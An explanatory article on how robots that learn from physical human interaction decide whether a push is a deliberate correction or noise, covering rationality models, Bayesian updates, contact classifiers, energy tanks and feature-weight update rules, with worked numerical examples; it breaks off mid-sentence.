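# How agents should decide whether a human intervention is a correction or noise

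## What does it mean to treat an intervention as a correction or as noise?

An intervention is any act by which a person changes or stops what a machine is doing, such as pushing a robot's arm aside, taking over the controls, calling out an order or pressing a stop button. It is a correction when the person steps in because the machine is doing something they do not want. Noise is the part of an intervention that carries no information about what the person wants. It can arise when an elbow bumps the robot's arm, a hand slips or a force sensor gives a false reading. A machine that learns from people has to separate corrections from noise, often using only a force and a direction. Robotics researchers study this problem under the name "learning from corrections".

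*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm moving someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The person notices that the arm is carrying the mug so high that it would break if it slipped, and pushes the arm down.

How the arm responds to the push depends on its controller. Arms that work near people most commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring attached to its planned path. At each instant the motors apply a torque of roughly K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity), where K sets the stiffness and B the damping. The arm gives way under the person's hand, which keeps the person safe. Once the person lets go, the spring term pulls the arm back to its path and the mug rises again. To keep the mug low, the person has to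 hold the arm down all the way to the table.

As Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains, this behaviour assumes that the planned path is right, so a push can only be a disturbance. A learning robot instead uses the push as evidence about whether the path is right. Bajcsy and her co-authors compared the two designs with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, who corrected an arm as it carried a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. People pushed with less effort and for less time when the robot learned. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1, though they found the learning robot no more predictable than the other. However, the experimenters had shown every participant the desired path and asked for corrections,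 so nearly every push was deliberate, and the study leaves open how much a robot loses by learning from accidental pushes.

### A model of what the person wants, and of how people act

To use a push as evidence, the robot needs a description of what the person might want. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, write it as a reward:

reward = θ · φ − λ × (human effort)²

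Here φ is a list of features, which are measurable aspects of the behaviour such as the mug's height above the table, its tilt, or its distance from the person. The objective, θ, is a list of weights that set how much each feature matters, and the person knows it but the robot does not. The last term penalizes the person's effort, since people would rather not steer the arm by hand.

A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can consider. For the mug, it can contain just two, "my path is right" and "my path is too high". If the person is actually worried about the mug's tilt, and the robot has no feature for tilt, the true objective lies outside the hypothesis space. Engineers call this misspecification, and more data of the same kind will not fix it.

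The robot also needs a model of how a person with a given objective behaves. A perfectly rational person would push only when pushing was the best thing to do, and always with the right force. Real people are less exact, so most of this literature uses a noisily rational (or "Boltzmann-rational") model:

P(act) ∝ exp(β × value of the act)

People mostly choose acts that serve their objective, and the worse an act is, the less often they choose it. The rationality coefficient β sets how strong this tendency is. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive a formula for it by assuming only that the person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option. A wider margin gives a lower β. They also point out that the formula needs a list of the acts the person could have chosen. A push is informative because the person could have kept their hands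 still, and a robot that is wrong about the alternatives will draw the wrong conclusion from the act.

To see what β does, suppose that pushing is worth one unit more to the person than doing nothing if the path is too high, and one unit less if the path is fine.

| β | Chance of a push if the path is wrong | Chance of a push if the path is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
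| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At β = 0, the person pushes just as often in either case, so a push carries no information about the path. Losey and colleagues make the general point that treating human forces as random disturbances means giving every possible force the same probability, whatever the objective. The conventional controller is in effect a learner with β fixed at zero. As β grows without limit, the learner treats every act as conclusive evidence, so a single accidental push can permanently rule out the true objective.

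*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to what the robot learns. This fits the table, since too low a β makes the robot learn slowly, while too high a β makes it draw firm conclusions from slips. Many systems nevertheless use one fixed β for everything. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β with the likely reliability of each human judgement used to train a language model.

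*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the model is useful but notes that it is not the only plausible account of imperfect choice. Random-utility models, common in marketing research, instead assume that people choose the option they value most after random errors have shifted their values. The larger criticism is that a single number for "noisiness" leaves out most of what is known about how people make mistakes.

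### What one push is worth

With a model of the person in hand, the robot can update its estimate by Bayes' rule. Say it starts with a probability of 0.1 that its path is wrong, the same starting figure that Losey and colleagues gave a simulated robot in a task much like this one. Say also that people push with probability 0.6 when the path is wrong and 0.1 when it is right, the second figure covering bumps and misjudgements. After one push:

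P(wrong | push) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

The push has quadrupled the probability that the path is wrong, but the path is still more likely right, because right paths were much more common to begin with. If the same arm is in a crowded kitchen, where the robot expects a push 0.3 of the time even when the path is right, the probability that the path is wrong becomes 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or about 0.18. This is less than half the probability in the first case, even though the force on the arm is the same, because the robot now assumes that accidental pushes are more common.

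The absence of a push is also evidence. With the first set of figures, a carry in which nobody pushes lowers the probability of a wrong path from 0.1 to about 0.05. A second push would raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, but only if it had a separate cause from the first. Someone who leans on the arm without noticing produces many force readings from one mistake, and a robot that counts each reading as separate evidence will soon assign a very high probability to a wrong path even when the path is correct.

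The 0.6 and 0.1 are invented. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence here on real rates. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place shapes into coloured holes 64 times and could grab it whenever they wanted. Half of them watched a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of trials if left alone, and the rest watched an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. People stepped in needlessly in 9.8% of the trials the competent robot would have got right, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent robot. They failed to step in during 2.8% of the trials the competent robot would have got wrong, compared with 11.3% for the incompetent robot.

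The researchers had predicted the reverse on both counts. They later attributed the results to people holding a good robot to a high standard and giving a bad one the benefit of the doubt. With those averages in the mug example, where the starting probability is 0.1, one push raises it to about 0.52 for a competent robot and about 0.83 for an incompetent one. Individuals varied a great deal around the averages, so a robot could not safely apply them to any one person. Still, the chance of a needless push depends partly on how the robot has been behaving, so a robot should not treat it as a fixed human trait.

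Few of those needless interventions can have been accidents, since people had taken hold of the arm to guide it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, describe a correction as something people give when they believe the robot is failing or will fail. A person can hold that belief in good faith and still be mistaken about where the robot was heading.

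### Two errors and their price

Even after estimating the probability that an intervention is a correction, the robot arm must still decide how to respond. It can mistakenly ignore a real correction or treat an accident as one. Any rule that makes one error rarer using the same evidence makes the other more common.

Aviation has examples of both, from autopilots that followed fixed rules and made no inference. In 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 descended into the Florida Everglades. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, investigators found that the autopilot had disconnected inadvertently and that the crew, busy with a landing-gear warning, had not noticed. According to Code7700's *case study eastern airlines 401*, a force of 15 pounds on that aircraft's control wheel was enough to override the selected pitch or heading. A threshold that low makes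 it easy for a pilot to take over, whether deliberately or by accident.

The crash of a China Airlines A300 at Nagoya in 1994 involved both errors, because the autopilot acted on an accidental input and then worked against a deliberate one. RVS's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya* reports that the pilot flying accidentally triggered the autopilot's go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from a landing. When the pilot then tried to force the nose down, the autopilot trimmed it further up. One of the recommendations that followed, reproduced in FAA's *ABS Recommendations* (2022), was that a crew should be able to take over safely at any altitude and in any phase of flight by applying enough force to the control column.

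A robot that does estimate probabilities can set its threshold from the costs. Let p be the probability that the path is wrong. Suppose that carrying on along a wrong path costs 10 (a broken mug) and yielding when the path was right costs 1 (a few lost seconds), with no cost when the robot chooses correctly. Carrying on then has an expected cost of 10p, and yielding an expected cost of 1 − p. Yielding is cheaper when

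10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 0.09.

In general, the threshold is the harm of yielding needlessly divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of ignoring a real correction. This reasoning also applies outside robotics. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers decisions in which different mistakes carry different penalties, and doctors reason the same way. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

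| Chance of a push when the path is right | P(wrong) after one push | Yield if ignoring costs 10 times as much? | Yield if it costs 4 times as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | yes | no |
| 0.6 (a push carries no information) | 0.10 | yes, barely | no |

At ten to one, the arm should yield however common accidents are, partly because the starting probability of 0.1 was slightly above the 1/11 threshold even before the push. At four to one, whether it should yield depends on the accident rate. The robot's prior confidence also matters. If it starts with only a 0.02 chance of being wrong, a push raises that to 0.11 if accidents are rare and 0.04 if they are common, so even at ten to one it should yield only in the first case. Either high confidence or a low estimate of the person's reliability can lead a robot not to yield, even if that confidence or estimate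 is unjustified.

How much harm each mistake does depends on the task. A robot arm holding a mug can give way to an accidental bump with little harm, but if the arm is holding a scalpel, moving suddenly when bumped could be the worse mistake.

### What to do now and what to learn

So far, "yield" has meant letting the arm move. When a person pushes the robot, it must also decide how far to change its estimate of the objective. Jeon and colleagues observe that pushing a robot away should change what it is doing and also inform it about the person's preferences more generally, and they extend this to switching it off. The two effects are easy to confuse because a clear correction calls for both.

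An ideal robot would solve a single planning problem in which θ is a hidden quantity and every push is evidence about it, but this takes far too long on a real arm. Losey and colleagues therefore have the robot plan as though it will learn θ at the next moment. This splits the problem into choosing the best motion given the current estimate and updating that estimate when a push arrives. As a result, the robot never acts to gather information. For instance, it will not lower the mug a little to see whether the person stops pushing.

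Once the two decisions are separated, they can have different answers. In the crowded kitchen, the robot's probability that its path is wrong is 0.18 after one push. At ten to one, it should give way, and by the same calculation it should keep the mug low after the person lets go, which impedance control fails to do. It should still estimate that its original path was probably right. These answers are consistent because the robot can be careful with one mug without drawing a conclusion about all mugs.

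The effects also last for different lengths of time. A needless detour is over in seconds, whereas a false lesson stays in θ and shapes each later carry until somebody notices and undoes it. The effect of missing a lesson can last just as long. In the shape-sorting study, Wang and colleagues judge the corrections that people failed to give more harmful to learning than the needless ones. Someone who grabs the arm unnecessarily still reveals what the task requires, but a robot that treats silence as approval will record a failure as a success.

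Deciding what to learn from a push also requires dividing it more finely than deciding how to move. The arm can respond to the whole force by moving where the hand moves it. But a person pressing the mug towards the table will often tilt it as well, perhaps without meaning to. If the tilt was unintended, the push is a correction for height but noise for tilt, and a robot that updates both weights learns something the person didn't mean to teach. Losey and colleagues call this "unintended learning", and their rules for updating θ try to limit it.

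Even the intended part of an intervention carries limited information. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes only that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced, not that it is the best the person could imagine. Value estimates trained on such comparisons, from 876 corrections by 120 people, were good enough to help infer people's goals. If a person pushes the mug down to twenty centimetres, that is evidence that the old height was too high, but much weaker evidence that they want it at twenty centimetres.

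## How does a robot work out what a push meant?

Before a robot can use a push as evidence about the mug's path, it has to determine that the person pushed on purpose. It then has to work out which part of the push the person meant. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately. Systems that distinguish deliberate contact from accidents usually don't learn from the contact, and in the best-known experiments on learning from pushes, every participant had been told to push.

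### Telling deliberate contact from accidents

The arms in this research have torque sensors in their joints. A model of the arm's weight, friction and motion predicts what the sensors should read when nothing touches the arm, and any difference between reading and prediction counts as torque from outside the arm. The difference alone doesn't show whether a person pushed the arm, because the table pushes back much as a hand would when the arm sets the mug down.

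Franzel, Eiband and Lee, in *Detection of Collaboration and Collision Events during Contact Task Execution*, sort contact into three kinds: contact that the task requires, deliberate contact by a person, and collisions. To exclude the contact that the task requires, their robot runs the task once with nobody touching it and stores positions, forces and torques at each instant. On later runs it compares new readings with the stored ones and flags a contact when the total difference passes a threshold set from training data. A classifier then labels the flagged contact using 0.17 seconds of readings.

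The classifier uses several physical differences between collisions and deliberate contacts. In a collision the force changes abruptly, which produces a burst of high frequencies, whereas a guiding hand usually builds up force more slowly. The collisions in the training data were also slightly shorter than the deliberate contacts. Work, which is force multiplied by the distance moved, shows whether energy is passing from the person into the arm or the other way. Work and velocity ranked near the top for usefulness under both ranking methods the researchers tried. The classifier needs neither the direction of the force nor the point of contact, so a person can push anywhere on the arm.

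Five people then tested the system while the arm ran a paint roller over a table. It labelled 92.5% of contacts correctly for the one person who had helped produce the training data, and 84.4% for the four newcomers. Most of the drop came from collisions that the classifier failed to recognise. Franzel and colleagues suggest that people who stage a collision with their own arm do it cautiously, so the sensor readings resemble those of a deliberate push. If so, the system may recognise hard, unplanned knocks better than the test indicates. The test also provides little evidence about how the system would label an unnoticed lean on the arm, which is accidental but not abrupt like a collision.

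*A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) describes two recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier readings. The first detects human contact. The second labels the contact deliberate or accidental, using the size of the force and how it changes over time but not its direction. The first network was right on 93.7% of readings and the second on 89.3% when tested on the person whose contacts they were trained on. With four new people, accuracy fell to 88.7% and 81.6%.

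With the new people, the second network again did worse on accidental contacts, mislabelling between 27% and 34% of their readings, compared with 11% to 15% of readings from deliberate ones. (These are ranges because Lippi and colleagues do not mark which axis of their results table holds the true labels.) Some errors come from the first moments of a contact, before the network has enough readings to classify it. In one demonstration, the robot recognised a deliberate push within a second, which is fast enough for guiding an arm but slow for reacting to a collision.

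The label determines what this robot does next. If a person deliberately pushes the gripper, the arm follows the hand and returns to its task when the person lets go. If the contact is accidental, the arm retreats to a safe distance. If the robot mistook a deliberate press on the mug for an accident, the arm would back away from the person's hand. If it mistook a bump from an elbow for a deliberate push, the arm would follow the elbow. Neither error affects the next carry, because the robot does not update its objective.

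The accuracy figures also depend on how common accidents are. In both sets of trials, staged accidents made up between a quarter and a half of the human contacts. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85% of deliberate contacts and 70% of accidental ones, close to what Lippi and colleagues found with new people. If half of all contacts are deliberate, a "deliberate" label is right 74% of the time. In a crowded kitchen where only one contact in ten is deliberate, the same label is right 24% of the time. A robot should therefore combine the label with what it knows about the setting, as it did with the push itself in the earlier calculation.

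### Measuring energy instead of force

The simplest filter ignores any force below some limit. *Interactive Learning via Physical Human Feedback using Uncertainty-Aware Energy Tanks*, a 2026 paper by Fiorini, Knauer and colleagues, shows how this fails when the task involves contact. Their robot picks up a bearing ring and inserts it into a measuring station. About six seconds into one run, ordinary contact with the surroundings produced a larger torque around one axis than the operator applied half a minute later to correct the arm. A limit low enough to let the correction through would have let the earlier contact through too.

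Their alternative is an "energy tank", a running total in software that fills when somebody moves the arm and drains the rest of the time. The robot keeps a separate tank for each direction of movement and each axis of rotation. With the terms rearranged, the stored energy E changes at the rate

dE/dt = (1 − h) × (force × velocity − drain)

h is the robot's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how intentional the contact is. It stays at 0 until E reaches a trigger level, then rises to 1 as the tank fills. As h rises, the arm becomes less stiff in that direction. Once h reaches 0.8, the robot records the arm's position in that direction as a point its future path must pass through. It leaves the other directions unchanged.

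In their settings, the trigger level for straight-line movement was 0.36, which is in joules if force is in newtons and velocity in metres per second, and the drain varied between 0.01 and 0.8 watts. A person who pushes with 10 newtons and moves the arm at 0.1 metres per second supplies one watt. That fills an empty tank to the trigger level in about 0.4 seconds at the slowest drain and 1.8 seconds at the fastest, so a one-second push has no effect at the fastest drain. A push of 5 newtons at the same speed supplies half a watt, so at the fastest drain it never registers, however long it lasts.

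The robot sets how fast the tank drains based on the demonstrations that taught it the task. Where the demonstrations closely agreed, as they did for inserting the ring, the tank drains slowly and the person has time to make fine adjustments. Where they varied, it drains fast and the arm soon stiffens again. Fiorini and colleagues compared this with a fixed, slow drain. After the operator had steered the arm around an obstacle, the arm with the fixed drain stayed slack for so long that it failed to pick up the ring. The varying drain also has a drawback. If the people who demonstrated carrying a mug held it at different heights, a later user who cares about height will have to work harder to get the robot to register a correction.

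Measuring energy also detects people who move the arm more readily than people who hold it back. A hand that keeps the arm still does no work on it, so the tank stays empty. If the mug is rising and someone presses down on it, force and velocity have opposite signs, and the push adds nothing until the arm starts to descend. The method can also mistake a soft object for a person, as Fiorini and colleagues acknowledge, because an object that springs back into shape pushes the arm along as a person would. They report no error rates, so it is hard to say whether the energy tank works better overall than the trained classifiers.

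### Real corrections that fall below the threshold

Each of these systems ignores contact below some threshold. When a real correction falls below it, the robot responds as a conventional impedance-controlled arm would, as if β were zero for that push. The person has to push again, harder or for longer, and weak or gentle people will have to do so more often.

If a robot discards a light push and then counts the carry as undisturbed, it loses the information in the push and also moves its estimate in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, a carry without a push lowered the probability of a wrong path from 0.1 to about 0.05. The robot can partly correct for this error if it knows how often its filter drops pushes. If the filter drops half of them, a carry that seems undisturbed should lower the probability only to about 0.08.

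Using different thresholds for moving and for learning also helps. In *Learning from physical human-robot interaction with velocity-controlled instantaneous responses and update thresholds*, Xie (2023) built a system like this for an industrial arm without torque control. The arm responds to a force immediately, and a separate threshold determines whether the force changes the objective. A person with a light touch can then move the mug even if the robot learns nothing from the push.

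### Pushes that ask for different things

Someone who deliberately pushes a robot arm may want it to slow down or stop, rather than change its path. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) describe a robot that helps take apart desktop computers and is trained to interpret a brief push as one of five requests: move the path this way, keep further away from this area, slow down, stop, or go to the other target. The pushes in their data lasted between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds. A small neural network interprets each push, and a rule-based planner supplies the possible next steps. The paper contrasts this with robots run by vision-and-language models, which rarely take force as an input.

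The network averaged an F1 score of 0.904 across the five requests. F1 combines how often the network's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers then retrained the network with less information to see what it depended on.

| Information given to the network | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Speed of the arm, size and direction of the force | 0.583 |
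| Also the distance to the edge of the work area | 0.712 |
| Also whether the push points towards a target or out of the work area | 0.841 |
| Also the place of contact and whether the next step is ambiguous | 0.904 |

The force alone was therefore a poor guide to what the person wanted. The same sideways push can mean "go round this" or "keep away from me", and the network confused these two requests most often. It recognised 88.9% of the pushes that meant stop and misclassified or missed the rest.

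None of the five labels stands for an accident. The robot registers a contact only when the outside torque stays above a threshold for several readings in a row, which filters out brief sensor faults. But an elbow that rests on the robot's arm for long enough will also register as a contact, and the network will then assign it one of the five meanings.

### From a push to a new objective

Once the robot has concluded that a push was deliberate and concerned the path, it still has to turn a force at one moment into a change in θ, the weights on features such as height and tilt. Losey and colleagues do this in three steps, building on the 2017 paper by Bajcsy and colleagues.

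The first step is to estimate the path that the person would have preferred. The robot takes its planned path and bends it in the direction of the push:

deformed path = planned path + μ A⁻¹ × force

The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the bend is smooth and the start and end stay where they were. Suppose a path has three points between its ends, all 40 centimetres above the table. A person pushes down on the middle point hard enough to lower it by 10 centimetres. With the simplest version of A, the points on either side drop by half as much, and the heights become 35, 30 and 35 centimetres. Without A, only the middle point would move, and the path would have a sharp dip.

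The robot then adds up each feature along both paths. Measured in metres, the total height was 1.2 on the planned path and is 1.0 on the deformed one. The last step changes the weights in proportion to the difference:

new θ = old θ + α (Φ of the deformed path − Φ of the planned path)

Φ is the list of feature totals, and α is the learning rate. If α is 1, a starting weight of 0 on height becomes −0.2. The robot now penalizes height and replans its whole route with the new weights.

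The rule follows from the noisily rational model of human behaviour, with some approximations. The robot looks for weights under which the deformed path scores as far above the planned one as possible, but it pays a penalty for moving away from its old estimate. For a single push, it maximizes

θ · (Φ of the deformed path − Φ of the planned path) − ‖θ − old θ‖² / 2α

and setting the derivative to zero gives the update. A large α makes the penalty small, so one push can shift the weights a long way. A fixed α also means that the robot gives every push the same credence, whatever its cause. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, instead estimate β for each push.

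The rule applies at every time step during a contact, so the weights keep changing for as long as someone leans on the arm. Song and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their method for bending a robot's path. At each step, their robot applies only the change in requested displacement since the previous step, so a steady push shifts the path once.

Bending the path would be enough if the robot only had to fix the current carry. The ring-inserting robot works roughly this way, since it stores corrected positions rather than the reasons for them. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where a person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The robot that only bent its path improved a little with each push, near where the push occurred. The robot that updated its weights followed the person's preferred path unaided after four pushes. It had learned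 to keep the cup away from the laptop, rather than how to move along one stretch of the route, so it could apply the lesson to the rest of the task.

The robot keeps a single best estimate of θ, whereas a full Bayesian calculation would track the probability of every possible objective. The researchers compared the two methods in a simulated task simple enough for both. The full calculation scored 0.55 and the single estimate 0.62 on a normalized measure of the reward lost by not following the ideal path. Both did much better than an arm that learned nothing.

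When the robot replans after a push, it starts from the beginning of the path rather than from where the person has pushed the arm. The arm therefore keeps pulling gently towards its current plan, so the person can feel what that plan is. If the arm offered no resistance, the person couldn't tell by touch whether it needed more correction.

In the first user study, described above, ten people corrected both this learning robot and an ordinary impedance-controlled one. The learning robot's paths also came closer to the desired ones (p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale where higher scores meant less effort, people rated the ordinary robot 1.25 and the learning robot 5.10. But the robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so a push could not teach it the wrong feature. The study therefore did not test whether the robot can tell which part of a push the person meant.

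### Changing every weight or only one

When there are several features, the rule above changes the weight of every feature whose total changed. Losey and colleagues call this "all-at-once" learning. It works well if people push precisely, but they seldom do, because an arm with seven joints is awkward to move. The 2018 paper that introduced an alternative starts from this problem. According to its abstract, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley reprinted in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), real users do not give corrections that isolate what they want to change.

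The alternative, "one-at-a-time" learning, assumes that the person is trying to change only one feature at any instant. For each weight, the robot predicts how the feature totals would shift if that weight were the wrong one, then picks the weight whose predicted shift best matches the push. This calculation is too slow to run during a push, so the researchers instead have the robot find the feature that changed most and update only that feature's weight.

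Suppose the robot already gives tilt a weight of −0.50, and the push that lowered the mug also increased the total tilt by 0.08.

| | Weight on height | Weight on tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −0.50 |
| After all-at-once learning | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| After one-at-a-time learning | −0.20 | −0.50 |

The all-at-once robot carries the mug lower but now penalizes tilt less, which is the unintended learning described earlier. The person has to push again to undo it.

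Losey and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes with a simulated person who wanted a cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person corrected the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically. The simulated errors all went in the same direction, which hurts all-at-once learning. Errors in random directions would partly cancel out over several pushes, so the one-at-a-time robot's advantage might be smaller.

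In the second user study, twelve people, eleven with technical backgrounds, each tried both rules on two tasks. In both tasks, the arm took a cup from the participant and put it down on a table. In one, it carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so two weights needed correcting. Participants had seen the path they were supposed to produce and knew which features the robot could learn and how each rule worked.

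When two weights were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with weights significantly closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, there was no significant difference overall. One-at-a-time learning did better at leaving the cup's angle alone, but was significantly worse at learning the height, which people were trying to teach. On both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants also reported less need to undo things the robot had wrongly learned.

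However, the choice of rule had no significant effect on how long or how hard people pushed, or, overall, on how well the arm actually moved. It did affect what the robot had learned by the end, which matters much more if the robot will carry more cups than if this is the only one.

The poor result on height is a reason to be cautious about the rule. Losey and colleagues do not establish its cause, but some pushes meant to lower the cup may have turned it even more than they lowered it. Under the rule, the robot would then have treated those pushes as corrections to angle alone and learned nothing about height from them, whereas with all-at-once learning it would have learned at least part of what the person meant.

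### When a person means two things at once

One-at-a-time learning could do best on the task with two things to fix because its restriction applies only to each instant. A person can lower the cup first and straighten it afterwards, and the robot will learn both. Some people may find it easier to teach that way, particularly if they know how the rule works, as these participants did.

The one-at-a-time rule fails when someone corrects both height and tilt in one short movement. Suppose the mug is too high and leaning, and a person pushes it down while straightening it. The push reduces the total height by 0.20 and the total tilt by 0.15. All-at-once learning changes both weights. One-at-a-time learning changes only the weight on height, because 0.20 is larger than 0.15. The person lets go once the mug is low and level, and it starts to lean again.

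The way engineers scale the features also affects which change counts as the largest. If the scale for tilt runs from 0 to 90 degrees, a change of 10 degrees counts as 0.11. If it runs from 0 to 30 degrees, the same change counts as 0.33. If the push also changes height by 0.20 on its own scale, the robot would learn about height in the first case and about tilt in the second. Losey and colleagues normalize their features to make them equally sensitive, which is manageable with the two or three features in their experiments. They acknowledge that real tasks may involve many more features, including some that make little sense to the person pushing.

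Both rules also interpret each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong end of a table. The person wants the bag at the other end, without the arms squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place but distorts the bag. The second moves the other arm to match and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone will conclude that the bag's shape does not matter.

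Their method scores the whole series of pushes against each objective the person might have. The score adds up the reward of the path after every push, with less weight on earlier ones, and subtracts the person's total effort. The robot then compares this score with the best that anyone with the same objective could have achieved using the same number of pushes:

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(score of the actual pushes) / exp(best possible score under θ)

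The first push can still fit the objective of preserving the bag's shape because the robot compares the pushes with the best possible score. Someone who cares about the shape still has to distort it briefly, because they can move only one arm at a time. Distorting it a little and then restoring it is close to the best they can do, so the pushes fit that objective well. The effort term counts against objectives under which some of the pushes would have been pointless.

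Nine people each corrected the two arms five times, and the robot had to pick the right objective from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it interpreted the pushes as a sequence, but only 31%, no better than guessing, when it treated them as independent. A third version, which waited until the end and used only the final path, succeeded 53% of the time. The final path was unreliable because people could never get both arms right throughout, so in some stretches the arms were heading for the correct place and in others the bag had the correct shape.

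Further pushes often made the independent learner's estimate worse. The probability it gave to the correct objective sometimes started high and then fell as more corrections arrived. More observations usually help when data is noisy, but here the pushes were deliberate and sensible, and the error came from the robot's assumption that they were unrelated.

Interpreting pushes together matters less when a person can show everything they want with one push. In a separate simulation with fifteen people, the version that used only the final path did about as well as the sequence method when people steered one robot, but much worse when they steered two. A single arm carrying a mug will often be the easier case. But if someone lowers the mug, notices they have tilted it and straightens it, the second push partly corrects the first, and a robot that interprets the two together can recognise that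 the person wanted the mug low and level.

The sequence method is also slow to compute, because to find the best possible score, the robot has to search over when a person might push as well as how. This search takes too long to run during the task, so Li and colleagues run it beforehand for a set of sampled objectives and store the results. The robot can then compare a series of pushes only with those objectives.

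## What should a robot do with a correction that fits nothing it knows?

All-at-once and one-at-a-time learning both change the weights on features the robot already has. Bobu and colleagues give an example in which a robot arm has no feature for distance from people. It carries a mug too close to someone, who pushes the arm away. The push also brings the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry the mug lower. One-at-a-time learning makes the same mistake, because height is the only known feature that changed.

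*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) turned this work into a general method for noticing such cases. The robot estimates which objective best fits a person's input and whether any objective fits it well.

### Why the best explanation can still be a bad one

A robot that uses only Bayes' rule can't tell when all of its explanations are poor. Suppose it considers two objectives that start out equally probable, and a push has a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.00001 under the second. Neither objective explains the push well, but the probabilities of the known objectives have to add up to 1, so the robot gives the first a probability of 0.99.

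*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot arm that helps its operator reach a target. When the researchers steered the arm towards a target outside its known set, the probability it assigned to one of the known targets quickly rose to 1. An arm that set its level of help by that probability would have taken full control from the operator.

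The remedy is to stop treating β, the rationality coefficient, as fixed. The robot keeps a joint belief about θ and β and updates both:

P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

The most probable β is high for an objective that explains the input well, so if it is low for every objective, none of the robot's known objectives explains the input well. Bobu and colleagues call this estimate of β the robot's situational confidence. They fix the length of the weight vector θ at 1. Otherwise, doubling every weight and halving β would give identical predictions, and β could not be compared across objectives.

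In the earlier model, β described how reliably a person acts on their objective. Here it also measures how well the robot's list of objectives covers what people want. A low β can therefore mean either that the person is unreliable or that the robot's list leaves out what they want, and β alone is not enough to tell which.

### Measuring wasted effort in a push

For full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task, Bobu and colleagues compute the joint belief on a grid of 19 objectives and nine values of β. The robot can do this after the demonstration ends. It must respond to a push while the arm is still moving, so for pushes they use a shortcut that estimates β without considering θ.

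The shortcut assumes that a person first decides how the features should change and then looks for an easy way to change them. The robot measures how the push affected the features it knows about, and calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect. If u is the actual push and u\* the smallest equivalent one, the probability of u is roughly proportional to

β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

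where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the weight on human effort. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives the value of β that makes the push most probable:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

The bracketed term is the effort the person seems to have wasted. Suppose the robot's only feature is height, λ is 1, and a push is a three-dimensional force, so k is 3. (The real calculation uses torques at the arm's seven joints.) Only the downward part of a push affects the height, so u\* is that part.

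| Push | Sideways force (newtons) | Downward force (newtons) | Wasted effort | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, towards the table | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Firm, away from the body | 10 | 2 | 100 | 0.015 |
| Light, away from the body | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The method works as intended in the first two rows. Someone who wanted the mug lower would be unlikely to push it sideways, so the second push gets a β one hundred times smaller than the first. The third row shows a weakness in the formula, which measures wasted effort in absolute terms rather than as a share of the push. A light push in the wrong direction wastes little effort, so it looks as well explained as a firm push in the right one. The harm is limited because a light push also changes the height very little, but a gentle person could still gradually teach the robot the wrong thing.

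### Scaling the lesson

The robot next has to decide what a given β implies about learning. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature, and recorded how often each value of β occurred in each group. When a new push arrives, the robot uses these records to estimate the probability that its features can explain it. The learning rule then becomes

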